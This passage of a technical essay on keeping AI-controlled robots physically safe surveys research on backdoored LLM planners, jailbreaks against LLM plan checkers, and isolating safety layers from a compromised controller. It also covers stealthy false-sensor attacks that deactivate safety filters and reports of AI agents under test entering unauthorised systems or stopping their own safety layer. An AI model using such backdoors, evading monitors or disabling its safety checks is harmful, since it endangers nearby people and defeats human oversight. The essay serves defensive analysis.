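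A harmful plan can also come from a backdoor in the model that writes the robot's plans. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference) studied planners in which a large language model stays on a central server and each robot adds a small set of tuned parameters. The researchers put the backdoor in the added parameters without changing the large model. They tested seven language models with two trigger words each. When a request contained a trigger, the planners produced the complete harmful plan in 97.3 to 100 per cent of cases. Without a trigger, they behaved normally at least 99.4 per cent of the time.

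In a household simulator, five of the backdoored planners had slightly higher average success rates than clean versions on six everyday tasks. The team also asked a real robot arm to serve an apple, adding a trigger word to the request. The resulting plan was to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a knife and cut a hand. The team had supplied a toy knife and a toy hand for the test.

Al Nahian and colleagues didn't test a motion filter, so we can only infer what one would have done. It would presumably have allowed every step before the last. It could have blocked the last step if it recognised the hand as part of a person and kept the arm away from people. But a robot that hands people their food has to be allowed near their hands, so the filter would also have to detect that the gripper is holding a knife.

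Other plans can cause harm without bringing the robot near a person. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that pours detergent into a glass and then pours the glass into a coffee maker. They also had a real robot throw away a container of medicine along with the box it was in. In both cases, the robot's distance from people, speed and force stay within safe limits. The harm comes later, when someone drinks the coffee or needs the medicine.

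### Longer prediction and better specifications

A defender of safety layers can reply that these are failures of particular designs. Looking further ahead would keep filters from getting trapped, and specifying more hazards would prevent more harm. A filter with a better *h* would still guarantee safety, as *h* defines it, for every possible command.

For collisions, this reply is largely right. A filter doesn't have to look ahead while the robot is moving if its designers did so beforehand, as they did by including the braking distance in *h*. Bao and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that an adversary can always steer a robot with a one-step filter into an infeasible state. They also note that many scenarios have no successful attack, which is evidence against this claim.

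Doing the same for a humanoid is difficult. Its state includes a position and often a speed for every joint. The robot can also hold its wrist in one place with many arm postures, and the posture affects how well the motors can move it away from an obstacle. Bao and colleagues call predictive control with a full guarantee of feasibility an open research problem. A solution would probably also make robots more cautious. For example, a robot would have to slow down near every door to protect someone who might step out from behind it. Owners may not accept this trade-off, although engineers understand it.

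Better specifications can also turn some common-sense hazards into geometric rules. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a robot that puts things on tables in a kindergarten. Children run into tables, and a can near the edge may fall on one of them, so the robot must place every object at least 10 cm from the edge. A filter could check this rule without any information about children, because the designers worked out the hazard in advance.

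A safety filter fails when the same movement is safe in one situation and harmful in another, and its state doesn't include the difference. The filter computes *h* from the state *x*. If *x* contains only positions and speeds, it can be exactly the same whether the robot serves peanuts to a child with an allergy or to a child without one. No choice of *h* can then permit one and forbid the other. Sinha and colleagues give a similar example in which turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance. The filter would need the maintenance calendar as part of its state.

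Designers can add the calendar, the allergy list and the contents of every bottle to the state. Each addition needs a correct source of information, which enlarges the trusted base. A camera can locate a glass much more easily than it can tell water from clear detergent. Sinha and colleagues argue that listing all such constraints is infeasible for a robot that does open-ended tasks in open-ended places, and I see no reply that keeps the specification short.

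Making the filter predict further ahead doesn't help much either. To detect the harm in the coffee maker, it would have to predict that someone will make coffee tomorrow morning and drink it.

### Checkers that are learned models

Language models can flag harmful steps, such as putting detergent in coffee, so several research groups use one model to check another's plans. Altaweel and colleagues built a test set by inserting 91 kinds of harmful behaviour into 750 ordinary household plans. They put some harmful steps in one block and scattered others among harmless ones. Six language models then judged the plans.

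When the models read each plan in one pass, at least 90 per cent of their alarms were correct. The weakest model caught 51 per cent of the harmful plans and the best caught 96 per cent. The models had particular trouble with plans to throw away keys, wallets or phones.

PROTEA instead checks a plan one step at a time, ignores irrelevant objects and keeps a record of what has changed. This helped the three weaker models catch more harmful plans. The three stronger ones caught about as many as before but raised more false alarms, for example when the robot only approached a bin. For one of them, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 93 to 69 per cent. That share would be lower still in a real home, where hardly any plans are malicious.

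Even the best result, a checker that catches 95.5 per cent of harmful plans, misses about one in 22. If its misses were independent, an attacker who tried 20 different plans would have a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one through, unless somebody reacted to the alarms. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, but unlike a proof, a lower error rate still wouldn't cover every possible plan.

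RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues tested on the seven requests above, comes closer to a safety filter. Its designers write general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model that never sees the user's instructions applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes precise constraints, such as a place the robot must not go. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan and replaces it if it violates the constraints.

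The RoboGuard safety layer reduced the success rate of RoboPAIR attacks in simulation from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it succeeded in 5.2 per cent of attempts. In tests of 35 harmful prompts on a real Jackal robot, RoboGuard reduced the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. It could also respond to new information. When the robot was instructed to find a person and run into them, RoboGuard allowed it to explore, then forbade the approach once a person appeared on the map.

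Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever plan the AI controller proposes. The proof has the same form as the one for a safety filter, but here a language model writes the constraints. The failures came from constraints that the model missed or got wrong. In some tests, for instance, it had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent, although the proof still held.

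Keeping the user's words away from the checking model prevents a jailbreak from reaching it directly, but doesn't make the model's judgement reliable. Odinokov and Yavorskiy summarise results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark of physical safety, in which every model tested violated at least 30 per cent of constraints when it had to combine visual cues, physics and the limits of the robot's body. Extra training improved the results considerably. PROTEA and RoboGuard also need an accurate description of the robot's surroundings, and PROTEA's design rests on the assumption that the judging model is trustworthy.

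A robot can use a learned checker and a motion filter together. If the checker approves a bad plan, the filter can still prevent the collisions it was built to prevent. To address the remaining hazards, the manufacturer can restrict the robot to a short list of actions and objects. A robot that only carries sealed boxes between shelves needs far fewer rules than one that cooks, and people can check those rules by hand. However, the restricted robot loses the versatility that makes an AI controller attractive.

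## Safety when the AI controller's computer is compromised

A misbehaving AI model can send only the commands that its software allows. An intruder who takes over the computer running the model can also stop sending commands in the middle of a movement, or replace the model with a program that attacks the rest of the robot. With administrator rights (root access), the intruder can change nearly every program and file on that computer.

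There is a strong case that the robot can stay physically safe even when the AI controller's computer is compromised. The proofs for Simplex and for safety filters hold for every requested command, including any an intruder could request. The system also needs a simple rule that the fallback controller takes over if no valid command arrives in time.

Securing the AI controller's computer is also much harder than securing a safety layer. The computer runs a full operating system, network services and a large model, and the manufacturer changes all of them often, so it will probably always have exploitable flaws. A safety layer's braking rule for a wheeled robot takes a few lines of code and may stay the same for years. If engineers can secure only one of the two, they should choose the safety layer, because the robot then stays physically safe even when someone breaks into the AI controller's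 computer.

All this assumes that an intruder on the AI controller's computer can't reach the safety layer.

### Why a shared computer fails

An operating system controls when each program runs, which memory it may use and which devices it may send messages to. A safety layer that runs as an ordinary program therefore depends on the operating system for its settings, sensor readings, processor time and link to the motors. An intruder with root access can shut down the safety layer, edit its speed limit, or leave it running and send commands straight to the motors.

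Accidents can have the same effect. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the main controller. If an operating system fault crashes the fallback controller or the monitor, the design no longer guarantees safety.

An intruder may not need root access. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) describes a quadcopter that runs an untrusted flight controller and a safety controller on the same small onboard computer. The untrusted controller ran in a container, a Linux feature that gives programs a restricted view of the machine while they share its operating system. It had one of the four processor cores to itself and could not access the sensors or motors directly.

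The team then ran a program in the container that only read or wrote a large block of memory. The drone drifted and crashed shortly afterwards. The program stayed inside its container, but it kept the shared memory so busy that the safety controller couldn't do its work in time. When the team limited how often each core could access memory, the drone wobbled and then steadied.

Two other attacks failed. In one, the team flooded the link between the container and the safety controller with messages. The drone flew in widening circles until the monitor detected the error in its attitude and switched controllers. In the other, the team shut down the untrusted controller mid-flight, and the monitor switched controllers because commands had stopped arriving.

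The experiment shows that engineers can defend a shared computer against an intruder who exhausts its resources, provided they think of every resource. It doesn't cover an intruder who gets out of the container, because Chen and colleagues assume nobody can. They also assume that everything outside the container is safe, although their prototype used ordinary Linux there. They recommend replacing Linux with a verified operating system.

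### Moving the safety layer to its own chip

One remedy is to move the safety layer off the shared computer, as Stanley Bak and colleagues did in 2009 with System-Level Simplex. The monitor and the fallback controller run on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, while the main controller stays on an ordinary processor. If the operating system on that processor crashes, the FPGA keeps working.

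Bak and colleagues intended this separation to protect machines from software faults. Three years later, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) used it to protect against attackers in *S3A* and called the result Secure System Simplex.

Mohan and colleagues were responding to Stuxnet, a computer worm that infected a Siemens industrial control system and reprogrammed one of its controllers. The worm repeatedly drove a motor up to 1,410 Hz and down to 2 Hz, when its normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. It also hid its changes, so the operators were shown that everything was working correctly. It had apparently arrived on an infected USB stick, so keeping the system off the Internet would not have stopped it. Mohan and colleagues concluded that even a controller that engineers have good reason to trust can be compromised. They aimed to detect intruders quickly and keep the machine safe in the meantime,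 without trying to keep intruders out of the controller.

The prototype controlled an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised cart had to keep upright by moving back and forth on a track. The cart also had to stay near the middle of the track. The main controller ran on a Linux computer, and the monitor and fallback controller ran on an FPGA.

In the off-the-shelf version of this pendulum, the computer reads the sensors. The team rewired it so that the sensors and the motor connect to the FPGA through a small microcontroller. The Linux computer receives a copy of the readings and writes its requested command into a memory area on the FPGA. The FPGA then determines what to send to the motor. This wiring meets the premise that only the safety layer controls the motors.

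The design also detects intrusions by timing the control calculation, which is short and regular and normally takes between 4.8 and 5.4 microseconds. The Linux computer sends the FPGA a message when the calculation starts and another when it ends. If the interval is shorter than 4.6 or longer than 5.7 microseconds, the FPGA treats the program as altered and hands over to the fallback controller. The calculation runs only 50 times a second, so the computer also has to send regular messages while it is idle. Otherwise an intruder could run code in the long gaps between calculations.

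The team imitated an intrusion by adding a loop of arithmetic to the control program. Even one pass through the loop took the calculation outside its normal range.

Detection takes up to 5.7 microseconds, because the FPGA has to wait until the calculation is overdue. The paper's abstract describes detection "within 0.6 µs", but that figure is the smallest change in running time that the check should catch. Even that is optimistic, because a calculation that normally takes 4.8 microseconds could run almost 0.9 microseconds longer and still finish before the deadline. An intruder who changed one number in the program, without adding any steps, might not alter the timing at all.

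For comparison, the team tested a monitor that tracked only the rod and the cart. When they sent the motor the voltage that would topple the rod fastest, this monitor took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack. (The results table gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.) The timing check is therefore more than 17,000 times faster.

Physical safety doesn't depend on how quickly the intrusion is detected, because a Simplex monitor switches to the fallback controller while that controller can still recover, however long the intruder has been there. Early detection mainly warns the operators and lets the fallback controller take over in an easier situation.

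Mohan and colleagues claim that the machine stays safe even if an attacker gains root access and imitates the correct timing. Their experiments used added loops and a hostile voltage rather than an attacker with root access, so the claim rests on the design. The design supports it well because root access to the Linux computer gives an attacker control of the requested command and the timing messages, but doesn't let them change the FPGA's circuits or connect to the motor.

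Mohan and colleagues also consider the objection that this only moves the security problem to the FPGA. They answer that the FPGA's only job is to keep the machine safe and that new features go into the main controller, so the safety circuits rarely need to change. They would either forbid anyone to reconfigure the FPGA while the machine runs or replace it with a chip whose circuits are permanent.

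### What an AI-controlled robot changes

Secure System Simplex is meant for power stations and factories. It assumes that only authorised engineers can access the trusted chip, that the control program is simple and regular, and that engineers update the system rarely and never remotely.

An AI-controlled robot fits these assumptions poorly. Neural networks' running times vary so much that the timing check would have to accept a range wide enough for an intruder to go undetected. Giving up the timing check is a modest loss, because the robot can still keep the separate chip. Remote updates are more dangerous. A manufacturer can safely send new AI models to the main computer over the Internet only if the safety chip can't be reached the same way. But then a technician may have to visit every robot to correct a mistake in the safety layer.

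Perception is an even harder problem. The FPGA can read the two simple sensors that measure the pendulum's state, but a robot that works among people often needs a large vision model to locate them, and a small safety chip can't run one. If the AI controller's computer runs the model and sends their positions to the chip, the intruder can falsely report that the room is empty.

One solution is to give the safety chip its own laser scanner and a crude rule, such as slowing the robot whenever anything comes within 2 m. The robot would then also slow down for chairs and open doors. Isolating the safety layer makes the robot slower because the layer can't use the robot's best information about its surroundings.

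Separate hardware doesn't improve the specification either. Mohan and colleagues concede that Stuxnet's changes would still have reached the motors if the monitor hadn't been checking the motor frequency. An intruder with full control of the AI controller can look for harmful movements that the designers never thought to forbid, and can spend much longer searching than someone who has to trick the model with requests.

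### Restarting the computer

A separate chip adds cost, and some existing machines have no room for one between the controller and the motors. Another approach is to let the intruder in and then remove them by restarting the computer from a clean copy of its software. Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, compare several such designs:

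- YOLO ("You Only Live Once") restarts the controller at regular intervals, whether or not anything seems wrong. It reloads the software from read-only memory and varies it each time, so that an attacker can't exploit the same flaw again.
- BFT++ runs several differently built copies of the controller. An attack that works on one copy should crash another, and the crash tells the system to restore all of them from a backup.
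- A third design disconnects the computer from the outside world after each restart and runs a safety controller. Before it reconnects, it sets an external timer for the next restart. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an intruder can't postpone it.

In YOLO and BFT++, the intruder can have full control of the motors for a while. The robot must therefore have enough room to survive the worst possible commands for that long.

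The wheeled robot from earlier moves at 1.5 m/s, can speed up or brake at 2 m/s² and must stop 0.3 m from a person. This comparison leaves out its ordinary reaction time. According to Al Maruf and colleagues, BFT++ needs at most two control cycles to detect the attack and two more to restore the controller. Suppose that each cycle lasts 0.02 s and that the robot accelerates fully during all four. For YOLO, suppose that the intruder has one second before the next restart, and that the robot moves at a constant speed during the half-second restart. In both cases, the restored controller then brakes as hard as it can.

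| Situation | Time before braking starts | Speed when braking starts | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intruder | 0 s | 1.5 m/s | 0.86 m |
| BFT++ | 0.08 s | 1.66 m/s | 1.12 m |
| YOLO | 1.5 s | 3.5 m/s | 7.61 m |

A robot that needs over 7 m of clear floor is impractical in most buildings. A motor that can't exceed walking pace would shorten the distance, and so would a faster restart. Abdi and colleagues note that many embedded computers can restart very quickly after careful optimisation. A computer that has to load a large AI model will usually take much longer. A walking robot also can't coast during a restart, and may fall over unless another controller keeps it balanced.

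Abdi and colleagues' own design restarts the whole computer only when a safety task hasn't finished within its calculated maximum time. A hardware timer triggers the restart, which reloads the software from read-only memory and comes early enough for the task to run again and still meet its deadline. In each cycle, the fallback controller queues a safe command for the motors before the untrusted controller runs. This design lets one cheap processor recover from a crash of its operating system.

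However, they designed it to handle faults. They assume that a fault can stop the safety controller's output but can't alter it, and that sensor readings stay correct. An intruder with root access could alter the output and keep reporting to the timer that every task had finished on time. Al Maruf and colleagues add that backup controllers may not help either, because an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them.

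Designs that do consider attackers also have limits. Al Maruf and colleagues don't cover attacks that use physical access to the machine or false sensor readings. A restart may remove an intruder, but it leaves the original flaw in place, so the intruder may get straight back in unless the system varies its software.

### Filtering commands on the robot

When the AI controller runs in a data centre, the safety layer can run on the separate computer already on board the robot. *A Modular Safety Filter for Safety-Certified Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bajelani, Attar and colleagues, 2024) explains why it must run there.

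An attacker on the network can change both the commands sent to the robot and the sensor readings sent back. If the attacker knows how the robot moves, they can send back exactly the readings that the original commands would have produced. The data centre then receives normal readings while the robot drives somewhere else, so no detector there can expose the attack. A safety filter in the data centre would also fail, because it would calculate commands that are safe for the robot's reported position rather than its actual one.

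Bajelani and colleagues therefore put the filter on the robot, where it can read the true state directly. The filter checks every command without trying to work out whether it is genuine. It searches for a series of further commands that would bring the robot to a state in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. If it can't find one, it sends the motors the nearest command for which it can find such a series. In a simulation of 20 mobile robots moving in formation, the filter kept the robots within their limits during attacks that a detector couldn't pick up.

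The guarantee assumes that attackers can't interfere with the link between the filter and the robot's sensors and motors. On a real robot, this is plausible if the link is a short cable inside the body. Bajelani and colleagues say that the filter may need changes if an attacker reaches that link.

This arrangement can be as effective as a separate chip against an intruder in the data centre, because the intruder can send only movement commands. But many manufacturers will also want remote access to install updates and diagnose faults, and an intruder who gains this access may be able to replace the filter.

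### Can software isolate as well as a separate chip?

A program can also isolate other programs from each other on a single processor, if it is small enough for mathematicians to prove that the isolation holds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012.

The aircraft included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers divided the helicopter's software into partitions and ran them on seL4, a very small operating-system core. A computer-checked proof shows that seL4's code does what its specification requires, including keeping partitions apart unless the designers have connected them.

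In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional attackers access to one of the helicopter's partitions, which an outside attacker would first have had to break into, and six weeks to do damage from there. The team could not get out of the partition or disrupt the helicopter's operation, according to Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who founded the programme. Before the rebuild, the team could have taken over the helicopter quite easily.

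Six weeks of failed attacks are useful evidence about what the seL4 proof leaves out, though they don't prove that an attack is impossible. The proof assumes, for example, that the processor works as documented and that the designers have connected the right partitions. It also doesn't automatically rule out the attack that crashed Chen and colleagues' drone, because a program can slow another down without writing to its memory.

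Unlike Secure System Simplex, HACMS tested whether attackers could reach the flight controls from elsewhere. If they had started in a partition that was supposed to steer the helicopter, isolation alone would not have stopped them from crashing it. A robot needs isolation to protect the safety layer from the AI controller, and it needs the safety layer to protect people from the AI controller's commands.

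### Isolation is computer security

Verified isolation is itself a security guarantee, because it stops software in one partition from altering the programs or data in another, even during a deliberate attack.

A defender of safety layers might reply that using a separate chip is a matter of wiring, and that a circuit diagram can show that the AI controller has no connection to the motors without any need for passwords, encryption or a security team. This reply is somewhat convincing if the chip is simple enough. If it had its own sensors, no way to be updated, and a single input that accepts two numbers of fixed length, an engineer could check it in an afternoon and it might stay safe for the life of the robot.

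But a faulty AI controller would hardly ever send a valid software update by accident. The engineer left out the update connection because an intruder could use that connection, and the chip has to handle malformed input for the same reason. These are security decisions, even though they are simple and the engineer makes them only once.

A robot can be physically safe without a secure AI controller, but it still needs some computer security. Isolating the safety layer concentrates the security work on a small component and its connections. This helps because people can examine a small component far more thoroughly than a computer with a full operating system. But it also makes that component an attractive target; attackers used the Triton malware, for example, against an industrial plant's separate safety controllers.

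### Do robots on sale have this isolation?

Manufacturers rarely publish enough detail to tell. More is known about the Unitree G1, the humanoid on which Bao and colleagues reproduced their collisions, because security researchers have examined it closely.

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that each could give an attacker root access to the robot's Locomotion PC. One attack works from the robot's local network, and the other starts within Bluetooth range. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rate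 the flaws as high severity and list firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

The Locomotion PC controls the motors, the camera and the speaker, Xakep reports. An earlier teardown shows what else runs alongside the motor control. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found that a single Linux system started all of the following:

- the main motion controller
- the program that estimates the robot's state
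- the AI chat service
- a Bluetooth helper
- a program that runs scripts.

Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot-security company and has an interest in finding problems, but this list describes the software's layout, and the 2026 disclosure is consistent with it. One of Laflamme's two flaws is in the chat service, and it gave an attacker control of the computer that moves the robot's limbs.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Laflamme does not list this among the things he did, but it is plausible because root access normally lets someone stop or change any program on the computer.

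Neither Mayoral-Vilches's description of the G1's circuit boards and internal services nor the reports of the 2026 flaws mention an independent safety controller that could have overruled the Locomotion PC. This doesn't prove that the G1 has none. Its motor drives may limit current or temperature by themselves, but these limits protect the motors and don't depend on whether a child is standing in front of the robot. On the published evidence, the G1 doesn't meet the isolation condition, and owners have no basis for assuming that it does. A laboratory that installed its own safety filter as another program on the Locomotion PC would lose the filter in the same attack.

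The flaws also undermine the assumption that robots fail one at a time. Laflamme showed that a compromised G1 could attack another one nearby, although he tested this with only two robots in one room. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier Bluetooth flaw, disclosed in September 2025, that researchers said could let an attack spread in the same way among four Unitree models, including the G1. A warehouse that relies on its other robots to keep working when one misbehaves could lose all of them at once to such an attack.

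Unitree responded fairly quickly. In July 2026 it closed a gap in its cloud service that the Bluetooth attack had relied on, so an attacker now needs the robot's key or access to the owner's account. It is less clear whether owners can fix the robot itself. Fakti.bg reports that Unitree has released initial updates, but The Hacker News could not confirm a corrected firmware version on 28 August, and Xakep still called the situation unclear on 2 September. Until an update arrives, the owner's physical safety depends on keeping attackers off the network and out of Bluetooth range.

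The G1 humanoid is the kind of machine people have in mind when they propose putting AI models in charge of robots that share a room with humans. It can't represent every robot, though. Industrial arms often have separate safety controllers or hardwired stops, and a G1 in a fenced laboratory poses little danger to anyone outside the fence.

### When the AI is the intruder

The AI controller itself, not just a human attacker, may compromise the computer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had entered computer systems they were not authorised to use.

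How easily this could happen on a robot depends on what the model's software lets it do. A vision–language–action model that outputs only joint movements would have to exploit a flaw in the software that reads its output to run a program. A language-model agent that writes and runs its own code can run one without such a flaw, and a manufacturer might let it write code so that the robot can learn new tasks.

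If the AI agent controlling the robot shares an operating system with the safety layer, it may wrongly issue a command that stops the safety layer or changes its speed limit, even without an outside attacker. A proof that covers every movement the agent could request doesn't cover a request to edit the file that holds the limit. The manufacturer can prevent this by running the agent on a separate computer, or in a verified partition, whose only link to the safety layer carries movement commands.

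## False sensor readings and the safety layer

A safety filter's proof is about the robot's true state, *x*, but the filter has only an estimate, *x̂*. If the estimate is wrong, the filter can work correctly and keep *h*(*x̂*) at or above zero while *h*(*x*) drops below zero and the robot hits someone. An attacker can cause this by falsifying the sensor readings, without touching the filter's program, its settings or its connection to the motors.

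### A person half a metre closer than measured

The wheeled robot from the earlier examples drives at a steady 1.5 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and its monitor starts to react at 1.0125 m. Suppose that every distance reading is 0.5 m too long. The monitor then reacts when the true distance is only 0.5125 m:

- During the 0.1 s reaction time, the robot covers 0.15 m, which leaves 0.3625 m.
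- Full braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.5625 m, so the robot reaches the person before it stops.
- Its speed at impact is √(1.5² − 2 × 2 × 0.3625) = √0.8, or about 0.9 m/s.

Other errors give these results:

| Readings too long by | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Stops 0.1 m from the person |
| 0.3 m | Stops just as it touches the person |
| 0.4 m | Hits the person at 0.63 m/s |
| 0.5 m | Hits the person at 0.89 m/s |
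| 0.8625 m or more | Hits the person at 1.5 m/s, before the brakes act |

The margin of 0.3 m absorbs small errors, whatever their cause. Beyond it, the impact speed rises quickly.

With the safety filter (*α* = 2) instead of the monitor, the robot still hits the person at about 0.6 m/s if the AI controller keeps requesting 1.5 m/s. The filter slows the robot to a stop at a measured distance of 0.3 m, but that point is actually 0.2 m past the person.

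A false speed reading has a similar effect even if the distance is right. If the robot measures 1 m/s when it is moving at 1.5 m/s, the monitor leaves too little room to brake and doesn't react until the person is 0.65 m away. The robot then hits the person at 0.5 m/s.

In *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024), a false estimate "deactivates" a filter if it would lead the filter to permit at least one command that is unsafe in the true state. For example, at a true distance of 1.2625 m, the robot should be braking at 1.33 m/s², but if its readings are 0.5 m too long, the filter lets it hold its speed. The word "deactivate" is slightly misleading, because the filter is still running, and its output would be correct if the person were half a metre further away.

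Deactivating the safety layer doesn't cause harm until something requests a dangerous command. Arnström and Teixeira treat this request as a second step the attacker must arrange. When an untrusted AI controls the robot, designers can't assume that step is difficult. In the braking example, a request to keep driving is enough.

### Where false readings come from

A badly calibrated sensor can produce the half-metre error by accident, and an attacker can produce it digitally or physically. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) mentions compromised sensor drivers and communication buses as digital routes. As a physical route, it cites research in which sound waves altered a motion sensor's readings.

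Cryptographic authentication lets the safety layer reject a reading that someone has changed on its way from the sensor. It doesn't help when an attacker aims a loudspeaker or a laser at the sensor to produce a false reading, because the sensor then sends that reading with valid authentication.

False readings can also make a safety function itself dangerous. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers falsified the speed measurements that a car's anti-lock brakes use. The brakes' response could make the driver lose control.

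### Attacks that raise no alarm

A sudden jump of half a metre is easy to notice. The estimator, the software that calculates the state estimate, predicts the next reading from a model of how the robot moves. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is the *residual*, and the estimator corrects its estimate by part of it. A common attack detector, the residual test, raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for ordinary sensor noise, and a stealthy attacker keeps the residual below it.

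Arnström and Teixeira simulated such an attack on a double integrator, a point that moves along a line while a controller sets its acceleration. This is the same model as the wheeled robot approaching a person, and their safety function also subtracts the braking distance. The attacker could replace every sensor reading and evaluate the filter's safety function, and knew the current estimate, the alarm threshold and how strongly the estimator corrected itself.

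The controller requested full acceleration towards the limit throughout the three-second simulation. The estimated position and speed stayed inside the safe set, but the point itself crossed the limit into the forbidden region. The residual test raised no alarm, even though its threshold was only 0.001, compared with the point's starting distance of 1.75 from the limit. The point left the safe set sooner when the attacker could falsify readings of both position and speed than when the system measured only position.

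Few attackers may know this much about a robot. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2025) therefore describes a second attacker, who starts without a model of the machine and without knowing the safe set or the estimator's settings. This attacker can read and change the measurements, and can read the motor commands and the estimator's predictions.

The test system was a simulated inverted pendulum that had to stay within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) of upright. After 100 seconds of observation, the attacker had learned enough to push the pendulum out of its safe set while the estimated state stayed inside. The residuals were no larger than normal measurement noise. An ordinary balancing controller supplied the commands, so the attack didn't need a malicious AI controller. Arnström and Teixeira say the approach also applies to filters that don't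 use control barrier functions.

Both results come from simulations of machines with only two state variables, and the attack would be harder on a humanoid with dozens of joints and several cameras. The 2025 attack also requires access to the robot's data path, since someone aiming a laser from across the room can't read motor commands. Authenticating the messages between the sensors and the estimator would stop an attacker who had compromised only that link. These attacks are therefore good evidence that a filter can't protect itself from false readings, but they don't show that ordinary computer security would fail to stop them.

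Arnström and Teixeira also propose a better detector. The usual test checks only the size of the residuals. The new detector also checks their direction, because false readings that deactivate the filter keep pushing the estimate towards the middle of the safe set, while noise pushes it in all directions. Each residual gets a score, with a maximum of 1 if it pushes the estimate as strongly as possible towards the middle. In the double-integrator simulation, the detector averaged the scores over a quarter of a second and raised an alarm if the average exceeded 0.9. It detected the attack after about 0.2 seconds, but raised no alarm when the false readings had random directions.

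The pendulum's residuals also had a clear bias after the attack began, so the same idea should work there. But neither simulation included an attacker who knew about the second detector and adapted to it.

### How far an undetected attacker can go

The residual test may still limit the damage. To avoid an alarm, an attacker has to keep every residual below the threshold, which may restrict how wrong the estimate can become. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate this limit for linear systems when the attacker controls all the sensors.

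Write *e* for the error, meaning the true state minus the estimate. Without an attack, and leaving out noise, the error follows

> *e*′ = (*A* − *KC*)*e*.

Here *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *C* how the sensors measure it and *K* how strongly the estimator corrects its estimate. Engineers choose *K* so that errors fade. During an attack, the readings no longer depend on the true state, so they no longer correct the error. The equation becomes

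> *e*′ = *Ae* − *Ka*,

where *a* is the residual that the attacker chooses, and its size can't exceed the threshold *ν*.

Suppose the wheeled robot tracks its distance from a person standing still. It subtracts how far its wheels have rolled and corrects the result with a range sensor. Let *K* be 5 per second and *ν* be 2 cm. A distance error doesn't fade by itself, so *A* is zero. Someone who controls the range sensor can change the error by up to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 m per second without triggering an alarm. After five seconds, the error can reach the half metre that caused the collision, and it can keep growing.

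In a machine whose state settles by itself, the errors would fade too. If they faded at a rate of 1 per second, the same attacker could never cause an error above 0.1 m. Stafström and colleagues prove that without this stability, an attacker who controls all the sensors can make the error grow without limit and still avoid the alarm. They suggest adding a local controller that stabilises the machine, but this controller uses the true state and so needs sensors that the attacker can't reach.

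Stability isn't sufficient. A filter may already allow for the largest error that noise can cause, and that allowance can be too small during an attack. Stafström and colleagues show that if the threshold is high enough to prevent all false alarms, their limit on the error during an attack is never below the limit in normal operation, and the two are rarely equal. They give designers three ways to respond:

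- Build the larger error into the filter. This keeps the guarantee but can make the robot much more cautious.
- Lower the alarm threshold and accept false alarms.
- Reduce *K*, so that the estimator relies less on its sensors. With *K* = 0, the attacker has no influence, but the robot also gains nothing from its sensors.

Their calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy, so engineers can do it before switching the robot on. But it assumes that the attacker wants to remain undetected. An attacker who doesn't mind setting off the alarm can send any reading, and the robot's safety depends on how it responds to the alarm. The wheeled robot can brake fully without using its range sensor. If the safety layer turned itself off instead, as the F-16's system does when a subsystem fails, an obvious attack would work better than a stealthy one. Even if the robot responds safely, anyone who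 can trigger the alarm can keep it from doing its job.

### Filters that allow for a limited error

If designers know the largest possible error in the estimate, the filter can allow for it. For errors of up to 0.5 m, the wheeled robot's margin would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 m, so it would start braking at a measured distance of 1.5125 m. With readings that are 0.5 m too long, the robot would stop 0.3 m from the person, as intended. With correct readings, it would stop 0.8 m away, which is too far to hand anyone a cup.

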